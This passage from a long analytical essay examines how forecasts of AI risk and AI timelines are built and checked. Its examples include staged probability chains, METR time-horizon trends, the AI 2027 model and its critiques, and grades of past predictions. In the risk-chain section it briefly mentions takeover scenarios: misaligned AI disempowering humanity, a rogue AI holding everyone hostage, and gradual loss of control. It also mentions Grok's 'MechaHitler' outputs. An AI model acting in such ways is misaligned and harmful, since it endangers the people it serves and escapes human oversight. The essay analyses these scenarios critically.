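Carlsmith thinks some claims really do have many parts. If somebody predicts that you will be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery, a forecaster should multiply the probabilities of the parts. The skill is in working out how many separate parts a claim has and identifying anything they have in common. For Trump's nomination, the common factor might be that he was a really effective campaigner. A forecaster in 2015 could have given that a 12% chance, with an 80% chance of the nomination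 if it was true and 1% if it wasn't. That gives a total of about 10% without dividing the forecast into six stages.

Carlsmith accepted that some of his premises might be more closely linked than his numbers reflected. He was considering a higher figure for premise 5, because AI that does a trillion dollars of damage might also tend to take over completely. Raising that figure from 40% to 80% would bring his total to 10.3%, which may partly explain why he later raised his estimate above 10%.

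The fallacy can't explain most of the gap between 5% and 77%, because Soares and Carlsmith disagree about the underlying questions. Soares thinks that safe systems are very likely to be much harder to build than dangerous ones, and that society would waste any warning it got. Carlsmith gives the first claim a 35% probability in his shorter chain, and he expects years of useful experiments on systems that are advanced but not yet catastrophic.

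### Ten stages to transformative AGI

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) uses a longer chain to argue that AI will be slow to arrive. The paper was an entry in Open Philanthropy's contest for essays on AI, which defined transformative AGI as, roughly, AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, so very powerful but expensive AI wouldn't count.

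| Stage | Chance by 2043 if the earlier stages happen | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| 2. AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| 3. Running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour for human-level work | 16% | 3.8% |
| 4. Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| 5. Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% | 1.1% |
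| 6. Regulation doesn't derail development | 70% | 0.7% |
| 7. Problems caused by AI don't derail it | 90% | 0.7% |
| 8. War doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| 9. A pandemic doesn't derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| 10. A severe depression doesn't derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that a combined probability above 10% would require stage probabilities that feel unreasonably high. Ten stages give a combined probability of about 10% if they average 79%, and about 50% if they average 93%. Neither average is unreasonable when success at one stage makes success at the others more likely, so treating these averages as too high is the habit Yudkowsky warned about.

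Critics objected that the chain requires success at every stage separately, when a big success at one can make up for a failure at another. Suppose AI has to become 100 times cheaper, and a forecaster requires tenfold improvements in both software and hardware. She would count a fiftyfold gain in software and a twofold gain in hardware as a failure, although together they are enough. The paper avoids this mistake because it combines software and hardware in stage 3. But very efficient algorithms would reduce the number of chips needed at stage 5, and AI that can do research could help design the robots for stage 4.

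A co-author replied that the probabilities already allow for such help, and that several would be far lower without it. He added that the product is so small because the individual stages are uncertain. The arithmetic is correct, but the result should make a reader uneasy, because someone who is unsure about nearly every stage ends up 99.6% sure of the outcome. That confidence is justified only if the stages are all necessary and largely separate.

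As of December 2026, none of the ten stages has failed. The first isn't complete, but Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in November that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. AI already does a lot of desk work for much less than $25 an hour, and it learns such work quickly when a computer can check the answers, so stages 2 and 3 are well advanced for part of the economy. They are much less advanced for physical work, which also needs the robots of stage 4. Companies are building data centres and power supplies rapidly, but whether that will be enough for stage 5 depends on how much computing power an AI worker needs. Nothing in stages 6 to 10 has derailed development.

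The chain's probabilities also depend on when each stage happens. A reply to critics agreed that slow learning wouldn't be an obstacle if AGI existed today. Slow learning matters in the paper because AGI might not arrive until, say, 2038, which would leave only a few years for training. Evidence that the algorithms are coming early should therefore raise the probability of stage 2 as well as stage 1.

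An early arrival also leaves less time for anything to derail development. On the paper's figures, the chance of getting through stages 6 to 10 is 38% over about 20 years. If the risk is spread evenly over that period, the chance of avoiding derailment between now and mid-2030 is 84%.

If the first three stages were complete and the other probabilities stayed the same, the estimate would be 10.4%, or 26 times the published 0.4%. But the other probabilities should change too. Cheap and capable AI would be working on stages 4 and 5, so giving each of them 80%, and the last five stages a combined 84%, would bring the total to 54%. These inputs are only guesses, and the first three stages aren't complete. Still, completing them would be such strong evidence about the later stages that the published estimate was probably far too low.

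### Five ways to avoid catastrophe

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reached a low estimate of AI risk by reasoning in stages. In a 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he listed five things that could prevent misaligned AI from killing or disempowering everyone.

| What could prevent catastrophe | Chance, if everything above it has failed | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
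| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training is enough to align them | 70% | 27% |
| Researchers find better alignment methods in time | 70% | 8.1% |
| AI has alarming near misses, and people shut it down | 60% | 3.2% |
| Even superintelligent AI couldn't defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

He says it is "totally fucking insane" for the world to run a 2.6% risk. He adds about 8% for the risk that people deliberately use AI to cause a similar catastrophe.

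Bentham's Bulldog denied committing the multiple-stage fallacy, since he had explicitly assumed at each stage that the earlier protections had failed. He thought Silver's case was different because a candidate who got through the first three stages would very likely get through the rest. He also pointed out that people can make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply.

In a reply, Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that calling an estimate conditional doesn't make it conditional. Bentham's Bulldog had defended his estimate partly by taking an outside view of each step, which here means falling back on general uncertainty. Harms shows that the same method can also produce a high estimate of the risk. If humanity has to survive superintelligence every year for a century, and 99% feels like a sensible guess for any given year, the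 chance that AI kills everyone is 63%.

Harms's best evidence concerns the two stages about alignment. Bentham's Bulldog's reasons for thinking that better methods would work include steering an AI's drives through reinforcement learning, which rewards some behaviour and discourages the rest. But that stage applies only if this kind of training has already failed. Harms calls this double counting and suggests combining the two stages into one, which would need a 91% chance of success to leave the answer unchanged.

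If Bentham's Bulldog would have said 70% when asked directly whether people will solve alignment in time, his final figure should be 8.6% instead of 2.6%. If he would have said 91%, splitting the question did not distort his estimate.

The missing update can be large. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that ordinary training and better methods each work 95% of the time if it is easy and 45% of the time if it is hard, or 70% on average. If ordinary training fails, the chance that alignment is hard rises from 50% to 92%, and the chance that better methods work falls from 70% to 49%. With the other stages unchanged, the risk of catastrophe is 4.4%.

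Harms also divides the shutdown stage into parts. The AI has to do something alarming, and people have to notice, unite against it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. Bentham's Bulldog had remarked that five steps with an 80% chance each will all happen only about one time in three, and Harms uses that remark against him. Lowering the chance of a successful shutdown from 60% to 33% would raise the original 2.6% to about 4.4%. But Harms is also multiplying stages, in his case to get a low probability of survival, so his figure needs the same scrutiny. For instance, a government that wins a frightening fight with an AI would be much more likely than usual to ban it.

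Part of his criticism was that training on human feedback is too weak to align a superintelligence, but he later added a note accepting that Bentham's Bulldog was probably using the term for current alignment methods in general. This wider meaning makes the 70% for ordinary training easier to defend. It also makes the double counting worse, because a failure at that stage would then rule out most known alignment methods.

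Harms also argues that the list of things that could go wrong is incomplete. It leaves out people slowly losing control to AI systems that outcompete them, and a single rogue AI holding everyone hostage while other AIs behave well. Either could happen even if most AI is aligned, so the 70% for ordinary training would lower the overall risk less than it seems to.

### Checking a staged argument

A reader who meets a chain of stages can start by building one for the opposite outcome. Suppose she estimates a 5% chance of catastrophe with one chain and a 22.5% chance of survival with another, roughly as Carlsmith and Soares did. The remaining 72.5% belongs to futures that neither chain describes, so the 5% is her forecast for only one route to catastrophe. For an overall forecast, she needs to say what happens in those other futures and count most of them as either catastrophe or survival.

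She can also merge neighbouring stages and estimate the probability of the combined stage directly, preferably before she sees the product of the separate estimates. For Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, she might ask how likely it is that AI will be good enough and cheap enough to do nearly all desk work by 2043. If she says 60%, she shouldn't also accept stages whose probabilities multiply to 4%, unless she can explain why physical work makes such a difference. Splitting a stage is also useful if she is willing to assign 98% or 99% where the evidence supports it.

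A forecaster should estimate the last stage separately, before she tires of estimating the others. It helps to first write a few sentences about the world in which all the earlier stages have happened, including the most likely reason why they did. For Silver's final stage, that means picturing Trump in the early summer of 2016 with enough delegates to win and a party that has failed for a year to stop him. Few people who pictured this would give him only a 50% chance of winning the nomination at the convention.

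Finally, she can compare the product with a direct guess. Suppose she guesses that an event has a 30% chance, but multiplying six stages gives 3%. To reach 30%, the stages would have to average 82% instead of 56%. She can check each stage to see whether it could reasonably be that high. If several could, the 3% was too low. If a necessary stage can't reasonably be above 10%, her direct guess was too high, perhaps because she had recently read a vivid story about the event.

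## What it takes for a forecast to be robust

A result is robust if it survives reasonable changes to the assumptions and structure of the model behind it. Raising each stage of a chain to see how far the total moves is a small test of this. Forecasters run larger tests on models of AI progress and often call their results "robust", but people also use the word for weaker findings. A forecaster may mean that her answer stayed much the same when she changed the model's inputs, that it did so when she changed the model itself, perhaps by replacing a straight line with a curve, or that several models agree.

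The commuter with the nine o'clock meeting can calculate her arrival time from the train's speed and the length of its route. If she would arrive by 8:50 at any reasonable speed, her forecast is robust to changes in its inputs. But trying different speeds won't reveal a strike, because her formula assumes that the train runs. Checking three travel apps won't help either if all three copy the same timetable.

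### When models agree

The biologist Richard Levins's 1966 essay "The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology" defends using several simple models of the same thing. Every simple model contains false assumptions, but Levins argued that if models with different false assumptions lead to the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on any of those assumptions. He called such a result a robust theorem. His example was the claim that species in uncertain environments evolve broad niches, which he derived from three different models.

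In a 1993 reply, the biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober agreed that anything all the models imply must be true if one of them is true. But if every model is false, it is unclear why a shared result should be true. The models may agree only because they share an assumption, in which case their agreement reflects how people built them. Levins's argument therefore depends heavily on the models being independent.

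An invented example shows how much agreement between models can raise confidence in a forecast when their errors are independent. Suppose three models each predict the year of some milestone from ten possible years. Each has a 60% chance of being right, and a model that is wrong is equally likely to predict any of the other nine years. If their errors are independent and all three predict 2031, the chance that 2031 is right is 99.6%, because three wrong models would rarely predict the same year.

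Now suppose that all three models rely on a single assumption, which is 60% likely to be true. They all pick the right year if it is true and the same wrong year if it is false. They agree either way, so the chance that they are right is still 60%. Most real models fall between these extremes. A reader can list what the models share and count their agreement as evidence only about the parts that differ.

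### METR's tenfold claim

One claim about the robustness of forecasts based on time horizons is correct but limited. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which announced its first results, states that if the measurements are wrong by a factor of ten, "that only changes the arrival time by around 2 years". Two years seems surprisingly little, because a tenfold error is the difference between an AI that can do an hour's work and one that can do six minutes' work.

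The claim follows from the shape of an exponential trend. If the horizon is H₀ today and doubles every T months, it reaches a target H after

t = T × log₂(H / H₀)

If the true horizon is a tenth of the measured one, AI needs an extra log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 doublings to reach the target. At METR's doubling time of seven months, these take about 23 months.

The doubling time is outside the logarithm, so errors in it matter much more. In their full paper, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) ask when AI will succeed half the time at tasks that take a person a month of working hours. They start from OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. Getting from there to a month takes about eight doublings, or 4.8 years at their doubling time. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the date would be 0.6 years later. If the doubling time were twice as long, the date would be 4.8 years later.

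The date is therefore robust to errors in the level of the trend, as long as the trend continues at the same pace. Most disagreements about AI timelines are about whether it will.

METR's estimate of the pace has changed too. In January 2026, METR (2026) published new horizons based on 228 tasks instead of 170. It estimated a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November 2025. The table applies the formula to three doubling times from that update.

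| Trend since | Doubling time | Delay if every horizon is ten times too long | Time from 320 minutes to a month of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 21 months | 32 months |
| 2023 | 131 days | 14 months | 21 months |
| 2024 | 89 days | 10 months | 15 months |

A tenfold error matters even less on the faster trends than METR first said. But the choice of starting year for the trend changes the forecast date of a one-month horizon by almost a year and a half.

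The new tasks also changed the slope of the trend. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 had been 165 days. With the new ones, METR's horizon estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The tenfold claim applies to errors that multiply every horizon by the same factor, since these shift the trend line without changing its slope, but errors that affect old and new models differently do change it. METR accordingly describes the trend as "somewhat sensitive to task composition".

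An outside reanalysis mostly supports METR's trend. METR treats the time each task takes people as exact, although it often comes from only a few attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in those times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 131 days per doubling, horizons grow by that factor in about five months. An untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could make the doubling time wrong as well.

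Doubling a time horizon may also be harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared METR's tasks with the results of 26 AIs and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. On METR's new figures, the early versions of GPT-4 had horizons of about 3.5 minutes, and two years later Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of an hour. Those two years include the easy stretch, so a trend that covers them may exaggerate how fast horizons grow afterwards.

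Forecasts of full automation also extend the trend far beyond the tasks METR can measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

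### The AI 2027 timelines model

The AI Futures Project published a timelines model alongside AI 2027. The simpler of its two versions starts in 2025 with an AI that succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take a person 15 minutes, and that task length first doubles in 4.5 months. Two forecasters, Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, each chose how long the tasks must be for an AI to count as a superhuman coder. Jurkovic chose about a month and a half of work, and Lifland chose ten years. The model adds a few months for the AI to become cheap and fast, then shortens the total wait to account for AI speeding up AI research. It repeats the calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs to produce a spread of dates.

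The forecasters also had to choose the shape of the trend. They gave about 45% of the weight to a steady doubling time, as in METR's trend, about 45% to an accelerating curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and the rest to a trend that slows down.

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the model. Much of it concerned the accelerating curve. If the first doubling takes T₀ and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

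T₀ + T₀(1 − α) + T₀(1 − α)² + … = T₀ / α

With the model's main values, the sum is 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. The starting horizon does not appear in the sum, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months however short it was at the start. When titotal used the formula to calculate the horizon in 2030, the answer was a complex number.

A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting horizon in the model's code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times shorter. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, but the median moved to 2035. The table, which leaves out the part of the model in which AI speeds up research, shows why the most likely date changed less than the median.

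| Horizon needed | Steady curve, starting at 15 minutes | Steady curve, starting at 15 nanoseconds | Accelerating curve, starting at 15 minutes | Accelerating curve, starting at 15 nanoseconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 45 months | 206 months | 29 months | 44.6 months |
| 10 years | 73 months | 234 months | 37 months | 44.8 months |

The change adds more than 13 years under the steady curve and at most 15 months under the accelerating curve, which produces the early peak.

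The accelerating curve's date is not robust, because it depends largely on α, which nobody had measured, and hardly at all on the starting horizon, the main thing anyone had measured. α is the percentage by which each doubling is shorter than the last. If it is 5%, the curve reaches infinity after 90 months, and if it is 15%, after 30 months. Every simulation in the original version set α to exactly 10%, so the spread of dates left out one of the largest sources of uncertainty.

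The answer also depended on the type of curve. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers, and they fitted almost equally well. By 2030, one gave an infinite horizon and the other gave a horizon of a few months. In another graph, titotal drew six curves, each defensible with a plausible story about which data points to ignore. Five of them put superhuman coders anywhere from less than a year to about ten years away, and the sixth never reached that level.

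The other version of the model, which its authors preferred, starts with a forecast of when AI will match the best human on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks. From that date it extends time horizons to a lower target, then adds estimates of how long it will take to close the remaining gaps between test tasks and real work. Both versions contain the accelerating curve, so agreement between them could provide little evidence for it.

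The authors also claimed that this version was robust. They had fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores that levels off at a maximum, which they guessed would be 2.0. They reported that changing the maximum "doesn't change the forecast much", because moving it by 0.25 moved the date by only about half a year. But the target score was 1.5, and every maximum they tried was higher than that. With a maximum of 1.4, AI would never reach the target. The authors defended their guess by pointing to scores that people had already achieved, and added "within this range" to the claim. The test also mattered less than it seemed to, because the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen by judgement, with the fitted curve as one influence.

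### The authors' replies

Lifland and Kokotajlo replied in June 2025 that their forecast depended only partly on the accelerating curve. Without it, they said, the rest of the model still gave a more than 10% chance that superhuman coders would arrive by the end of 2027. This is a good way to answer a criticism, because it shows the forecast without the disputed assumption. But the chance was much lower than the figure of about 55% that the time-horizon version published in April had given with Lifland's inputs. Even the "steady" curve in the model speeds up over time, because AI starts to help with research.

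A longer reply, published in December 2025, argues that the 15-nanosecond test changes one input while wrongly keeping another fixed. It holds that how long a doubling takes depends on how capable AI already is, so a much weaker AI would be at an earlier point on the same curve, where doublings are slower. Extended backwards, the curve gives a doubling time of about 16 years at 15 nanoseconds, and the horizon would become infinite after about 163 years.

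That is a reasonable answer if the test is about a world in which AI was much weaker in 2025, but it doesn't help if the test is about measurement error. If METR had the pace of growth right but every true horizon were a tenth of the reported one, the current doubling would still take 4.5 months, and the accelerating curve would still reach infinity in 45 months.

The authors did not abandon acceleration, and by December they thought they should have given it more than 45% of the weight. They argued that an AI better than people at every task, however long, would have an infinite horizon, which a steady doubling time can never produce. Kwa and colleagues had made the same point about artificial general intelligence. The authors added that long projects depend mostly on planning and correcting mistakes, and that these skills carry over between projects better than specialised knowledge does.

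Both arguments suggest that growth in horizons will eventually speed up. Neither shows that the speed-up had started by 2025, or that each doubling should take 10% less time than the last. METR reports that a steady exponential fits the horizons of models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, which also reaches infinity on a finite date. The forecasters agreed that the data were not strong evidence for acceleration, and said they were very open to using a different function.

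titotal had also argued that people should not base life decisions on a model without strong theoretical or empirical support. The authors answered that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". Someone deciding whether to go to law school has to assume something about when AI will be able to do legal work, even if she never puts a number on it. They are right that a rough model can improve on having none. But the best available model can still give an answer that changes whenever someone revises it, and titotal's alternative of looking for robust plans, which do acceptably well across many futures, doesn't require a precise date.

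The authors conceded several points and paid titotal $500. They withdrew an argument for acceleration based on companies releasing models sooner after training them, because titotal had shown that it pointed to slower growth. They agreed that the RE-Bench stage had little purpose. They also admitted that a graph they had shared widely, which Alexander had called AI 2027's prediction, did not come from the model.

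The concessions that changed the forecast concerned its code and structure. Fixing one error in how it modeled AI speeding up research pushed back the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. The forecasters then combined all the corrections suggested by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, with a few of their own. With Lifland's inputs, these changes moved the median in the time-horizon version from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

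The median was therefore not robust. The more modest claim, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, did survive the corrections, since 30% is still a serious possibility. Authors and critics can easily end up arguing about different claims here, because a model may be too fragile to support a date but good enough to show that an early date can't be ruled out.

### How the model changed

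The AI Futures Project released a new model in December 2025 that merged the two earlier versions, dropped RE-Bench, and represented the automation of research in more detail. It also accounted for software improvements getting harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The new model put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the April model did, even though the project now gave more weight to accelerating horizons. For comparison, a tenfold error in METR's measurements would have moved the date on METR's original trend by about two years.

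The new model still relied on time horizons, a method that the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* said in August 2026 had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree strongly about how much the trend will accelerate, which leads to very different dates.

Two other methods were therefore added. One uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers at a leading AI company work with AI. The other uses the company's revenue, which the model relates to how capable the company's AI is. Each forecaster guesses how much revenue a company would have when it reaches the milestone.

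Coding uplift is the authors' favourite, and a simple version fits on one line. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the quantity that grows is uplift minus 1. If the uplift is U₀ now, (uplift − 1) doubles every D months, and an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of U, the wait is

t = D × log₂((U − 1) / (U₀ − 1))

Kokotajlo's estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20. These give a wait of 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, from August 2026 to May 2028. A target is easier to choose here than with time horizons. Using the full model's median target of 32 instead of 20 adds less than four months, while the difference between Jurkovic's and Lifland's target horizons was worth more than two years on the steady curve.

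With Kokotajlo's inputs, the full model gave similar dates whether it used horizons, uplift or revenue. The authors were surprised by this and called it "a somewhat encouraging sign" of robustness, but said they were still very uncertain. Horizons, uplift and revenue are quite different measurements, so their agreement is some evidence about how capable an Automated Coder has to be. But Orzack and Sober's objection applies, because all three methods feed into one model, with the same assumptions about computing power and about how research responds to automation. The same person also chose the inputs for all three. The authors wrote that they had tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

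The methods' agreement could not rule out an error in the parts they shared, or a surprise that none of them had captured. The three forecasters' own medians still ranged from late 2027 to early 2030. In November, Lifland and colleagues called the speed-up METR had just estimated "very unexpected".

### What a reader should ask to see

Anyone who calls a forecast robust should be able to show how it changes when each input changes alone and when several change together. The simple uplift model is small enough for a reader to do this with a calculator. In the table, 1.04 is roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound for current uplift, and 4 is the average from a survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026. The survey also suggests a doubling time of 3.5 months. The 10-month doubling time is an invented value, twice Kokotajlo's estimate.

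| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| No change | May 2028 |
| Target uplift is 32 | September 2028 |
| Current uplift is 4 | September 2027 |
| Current uplift is 1.04 | May 2030 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Doubling time is 10 months | March 2030 |
| Current uplift is 4 and doubling time is 3.5 months | May 2027 |
| Current uplift is 1.04 and doubling time is 10 months | January 2034 |

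Each of the two pessimistic changes alone delays the date by about two years. Together they delay it by more than five and a half years, because the model multiplies the number of doublings by the length of each one. Someone who saw only the results of changing one value at a time would think that 2030 was about as late as the model could go. Both pessimistic values may be unlikely to hold at once, so a good joint analysis also weights each combination by its probability.

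In a fuller example, Kwa and colleagues made 10,000 random changes to their data for each of several sources of error, including the choice of tasks, the choice of models and the times people took. They showed the effect of each source separately and then combined them, which gave an 80% chance that AI would reach a one-month horizon between late 2028 and early 2031. When they used only the trend from 2024 and 2025, half the probability fell in 2027 and early 2028.

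The most important information is in the caption under their chart, which says that the analysis does not account for future changes in the trend or for whether the results apply to real work, and that most of their uncertainty comes from these two things. Readers should ask every forecaster to name the assumption that would change the answer most. That assumption is often missing from the sensitivity analysis because it is built into the model's structure and has no number to vary. For instance, every row in the uplift table assumes that (uplift − 1) keeps doubling at a constant rate.

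A forecaster should also show how well the model fits the past. titotal checked this for the AI 2027 model by running it backwards. The model implied that AI research in 2022 had gone at about 0.6 times its speed without AI, as if AI tools had been slowing researchers down. The cause was the coding error that had made the forecast nine months too early. After the correction, the accelerating curve fitted the old horizons much better. The AI 2027 team admitted that this was partly luck, since they hadn't checked the fit before publishing.

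Fitting a model to early data and checking whether it predicts later data is a harder test. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months over the whole period since 2019, and every 104 days based on models from 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, had a horizon of about an hour. Nine months later, the best horizon would be about two and a half hours on the slower trend and about six on the faster one. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, was five hours and twenty minutes, with a range from just under three hours to about twelve. This result clearly favours the faster trend.

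Nine months of data can't show whether the trend in AI time horizons is steady or accelerating. Over that period, a constant doubling time of 4.5 months multiplies the horizon by 4, and AI 2027's accelerating curve multiplies it by 4.3. That difference is too small to detect when the top of METR's range for Opus 4.5 alone is more than four times the bottom.

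## Checking a scenario against events

Anyone could test METR's trend by checking it against the next model. A conditional forecast can be judged right or wrong only if its condition comes true.

The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the commuter's 8:10 runs on 84 mornings out of 100, and she is on time on 80 of them. The 16 strike mornings don't count. Over the other 84, her 95% forecast has an average score of 0.045, which is about the lowest possible for any single probability used every morning.

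Suppose her condition had been "if the trains are running normally". For each of the four mornings when the train ran and she was late, she can probably remember a signal fault or a crowded platform and decide that the trains weren't running normally. Her record becomes 80 out of 80 and her score improves to 0.0025. She could do this without lying. Tetlock (1998), in *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, found that experts protected their conditional forecasts from refutation by arguing that the predicted outcome had nearly happened. A summary of his later book by the investment research site CXO Advisory adds "off on timing" and bad luck to these defences.

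The commuter can avoid the problem by writing "if the 8:10 leaves by 8:20". Anyone on the platform can check this condition before she knows whether she will be late. She can also forecast how often the train will run, which gives her a forecast to check even on strike mornings.

Forecasts about AI often have the looser kind of condition. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's forecasters admitted that they hadn't been clear about whether their dates allowed for a government slowdown. Their supporting material implied that the dates did, but some forecasters had assumed they didn't. Since August 2026 their forecasts have assumed that AI goes "as fast as is technically feasible".

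The condition that companies go as fast as is technically feasible tells readers what the forecasters mean, but it would be a poor way to settle a bet. A company that holds back a model for a month of safety tests doesn't meet it, so if a milestone came late, the forecasters could nearly always call the forecast void. That would be harder under their November condition of no "substantial deliberate slowdown", though somebody would still have to decide what is substantial. Strangers could settle a bet with a condition such as "no law, treaty or public pledge stops a leading company from training larger models for more than three months before the end of 2027".

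Dated claims about earlier years are also useful because readers can check them long before the disputed condition matters. Kokotajlo and colleagues tried to make AI 2027 "as concrete and quantitative as possible", and its chapters on 2025 contain many such claims.

### The authors' own marks for AI 2027

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded the scenario on February 12 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each quantitative prediction, they estimated a pace, which is how fast the world had moved compared with the scenario. If the scenario reaches some level after ten months and the world takes twenty, the pace is 0.5.

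They put the overall pace at roughly 65%, with results from 58% to 66% depending on how they averaged the categories of prediction. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which they consider less central than what AI can do with it. That seems a good reason, and the choice made their record look worse.

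| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months among the top US companies |

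The scenario was most clearly right about revenue and most clearly wrong about SWE-bench, where AI gained only 2.5 of the predicted 13 points. Computing power grew mostly on pace, although Lifland and Kokotajlo think nobody had done a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released before the scenario came out. AI was also speeding up AI research less than the scenario predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo put the speed-up at the end of 2025 at about the level they had originally estimated for April.

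Whether growth in time horizons matched the prediction depends on what counts as the prediction. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 model in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. But they grew at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the graph that the team had shared, which contained an error. The first figure is arguably a fairer test of the team's understanding of AI, but the second has to be used to judge what the team told the public, because readers saw the graph.

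Most of the descriptive predictions were largely accurate. The story's personal assistants of 2025 could order a burrito but struggled to attract users, and its coding agents worked more and more on their own, both of which fit what happened. Lifland and Kokotajlo acknowledge that some of the successes were easy. For example, the passage on how companies train a model to follow a written specification was already true when they published it.

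They were less sure how to mark the scenario's claim that AI in real use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, started calling itself "MechaHitler". A footnote in the scenario had excluded behaviour that users deliberately provoke, but it didn't settle this case because Grok's behaviour was only partly provoked.

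Dividing the number of months in a scenario by the pace also gives a date. AI 2027 begins in April 2025 and has coding fully automated about 21 months later. At 65% of the scenario's pace, full automation would take 32 months and arrive in late 2027, and superintelligence would follow in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

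In July 2026 they added a note to the post saying that, with more data, the pace looked more like 75%. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* in August gave a range of 70–90%. Part of the difference from February may be because the forecasters had dropped the older predictions from their list. These included the SWE-bench miss, but also predictions about computing power, which had mostly gone well.

The August review judged the story's early 2026 chapter on coding automation "very on-point" and the next one, "China Wakes Up", a miss. In that chapter the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a priority, but there was no sign that it had done so. The biggest numerical error was about how much the public cares about AI, because the survey the forecasters had chosen to measure this showed no increase. They wondered whether they should have chosen a better measure,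 since AI does seem to be on people's minds more than it was. They may be right, but switching measures after a miss would be a way of explaining away the error.

### Marks from outsiders

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an earlier forum post by an outsider from October 2025, is more generous. It concludes that the predictions for August had come true in September, late by "weeks, not months". For SWE-bench, the post uses scores from runs in which a model makes several attempts and another program picks the best one. On that basis it gives Claude Opus 4.1 a score of 80%, while Lifland and Kokotajlo gave the same model 74.5%.

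Commenters were stricter. One pointed out that a prediction made in April for August covers only four months, so reaching it in late September means progress was 20–25% slower than predicted. Another accepted the generous scores and still found progress 33% slower, at two percentage points a month instead of three. The post had also compared a forecast about OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, with results from a revised version of the test.

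Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and called AI 2027 one of the most accurate. His figure for the scenario's overall pace comes from the AI Futures Project's own August review, so it isn't an independent check. His revenue comparison is more useful. The scenario has the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion.

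### The record of "What 2026 Looks Like"

Much of the trust in AI 2027 comes from Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", which he published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Alexander wrote in his introduction to AI 2027 on Astral Codex Ten that someone who missed the date on the earlier scenario might take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years since.

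*Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025) assesses the scenario more systematically. Its author picked out 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and spent about an hour grading them, mostly by intuition.

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
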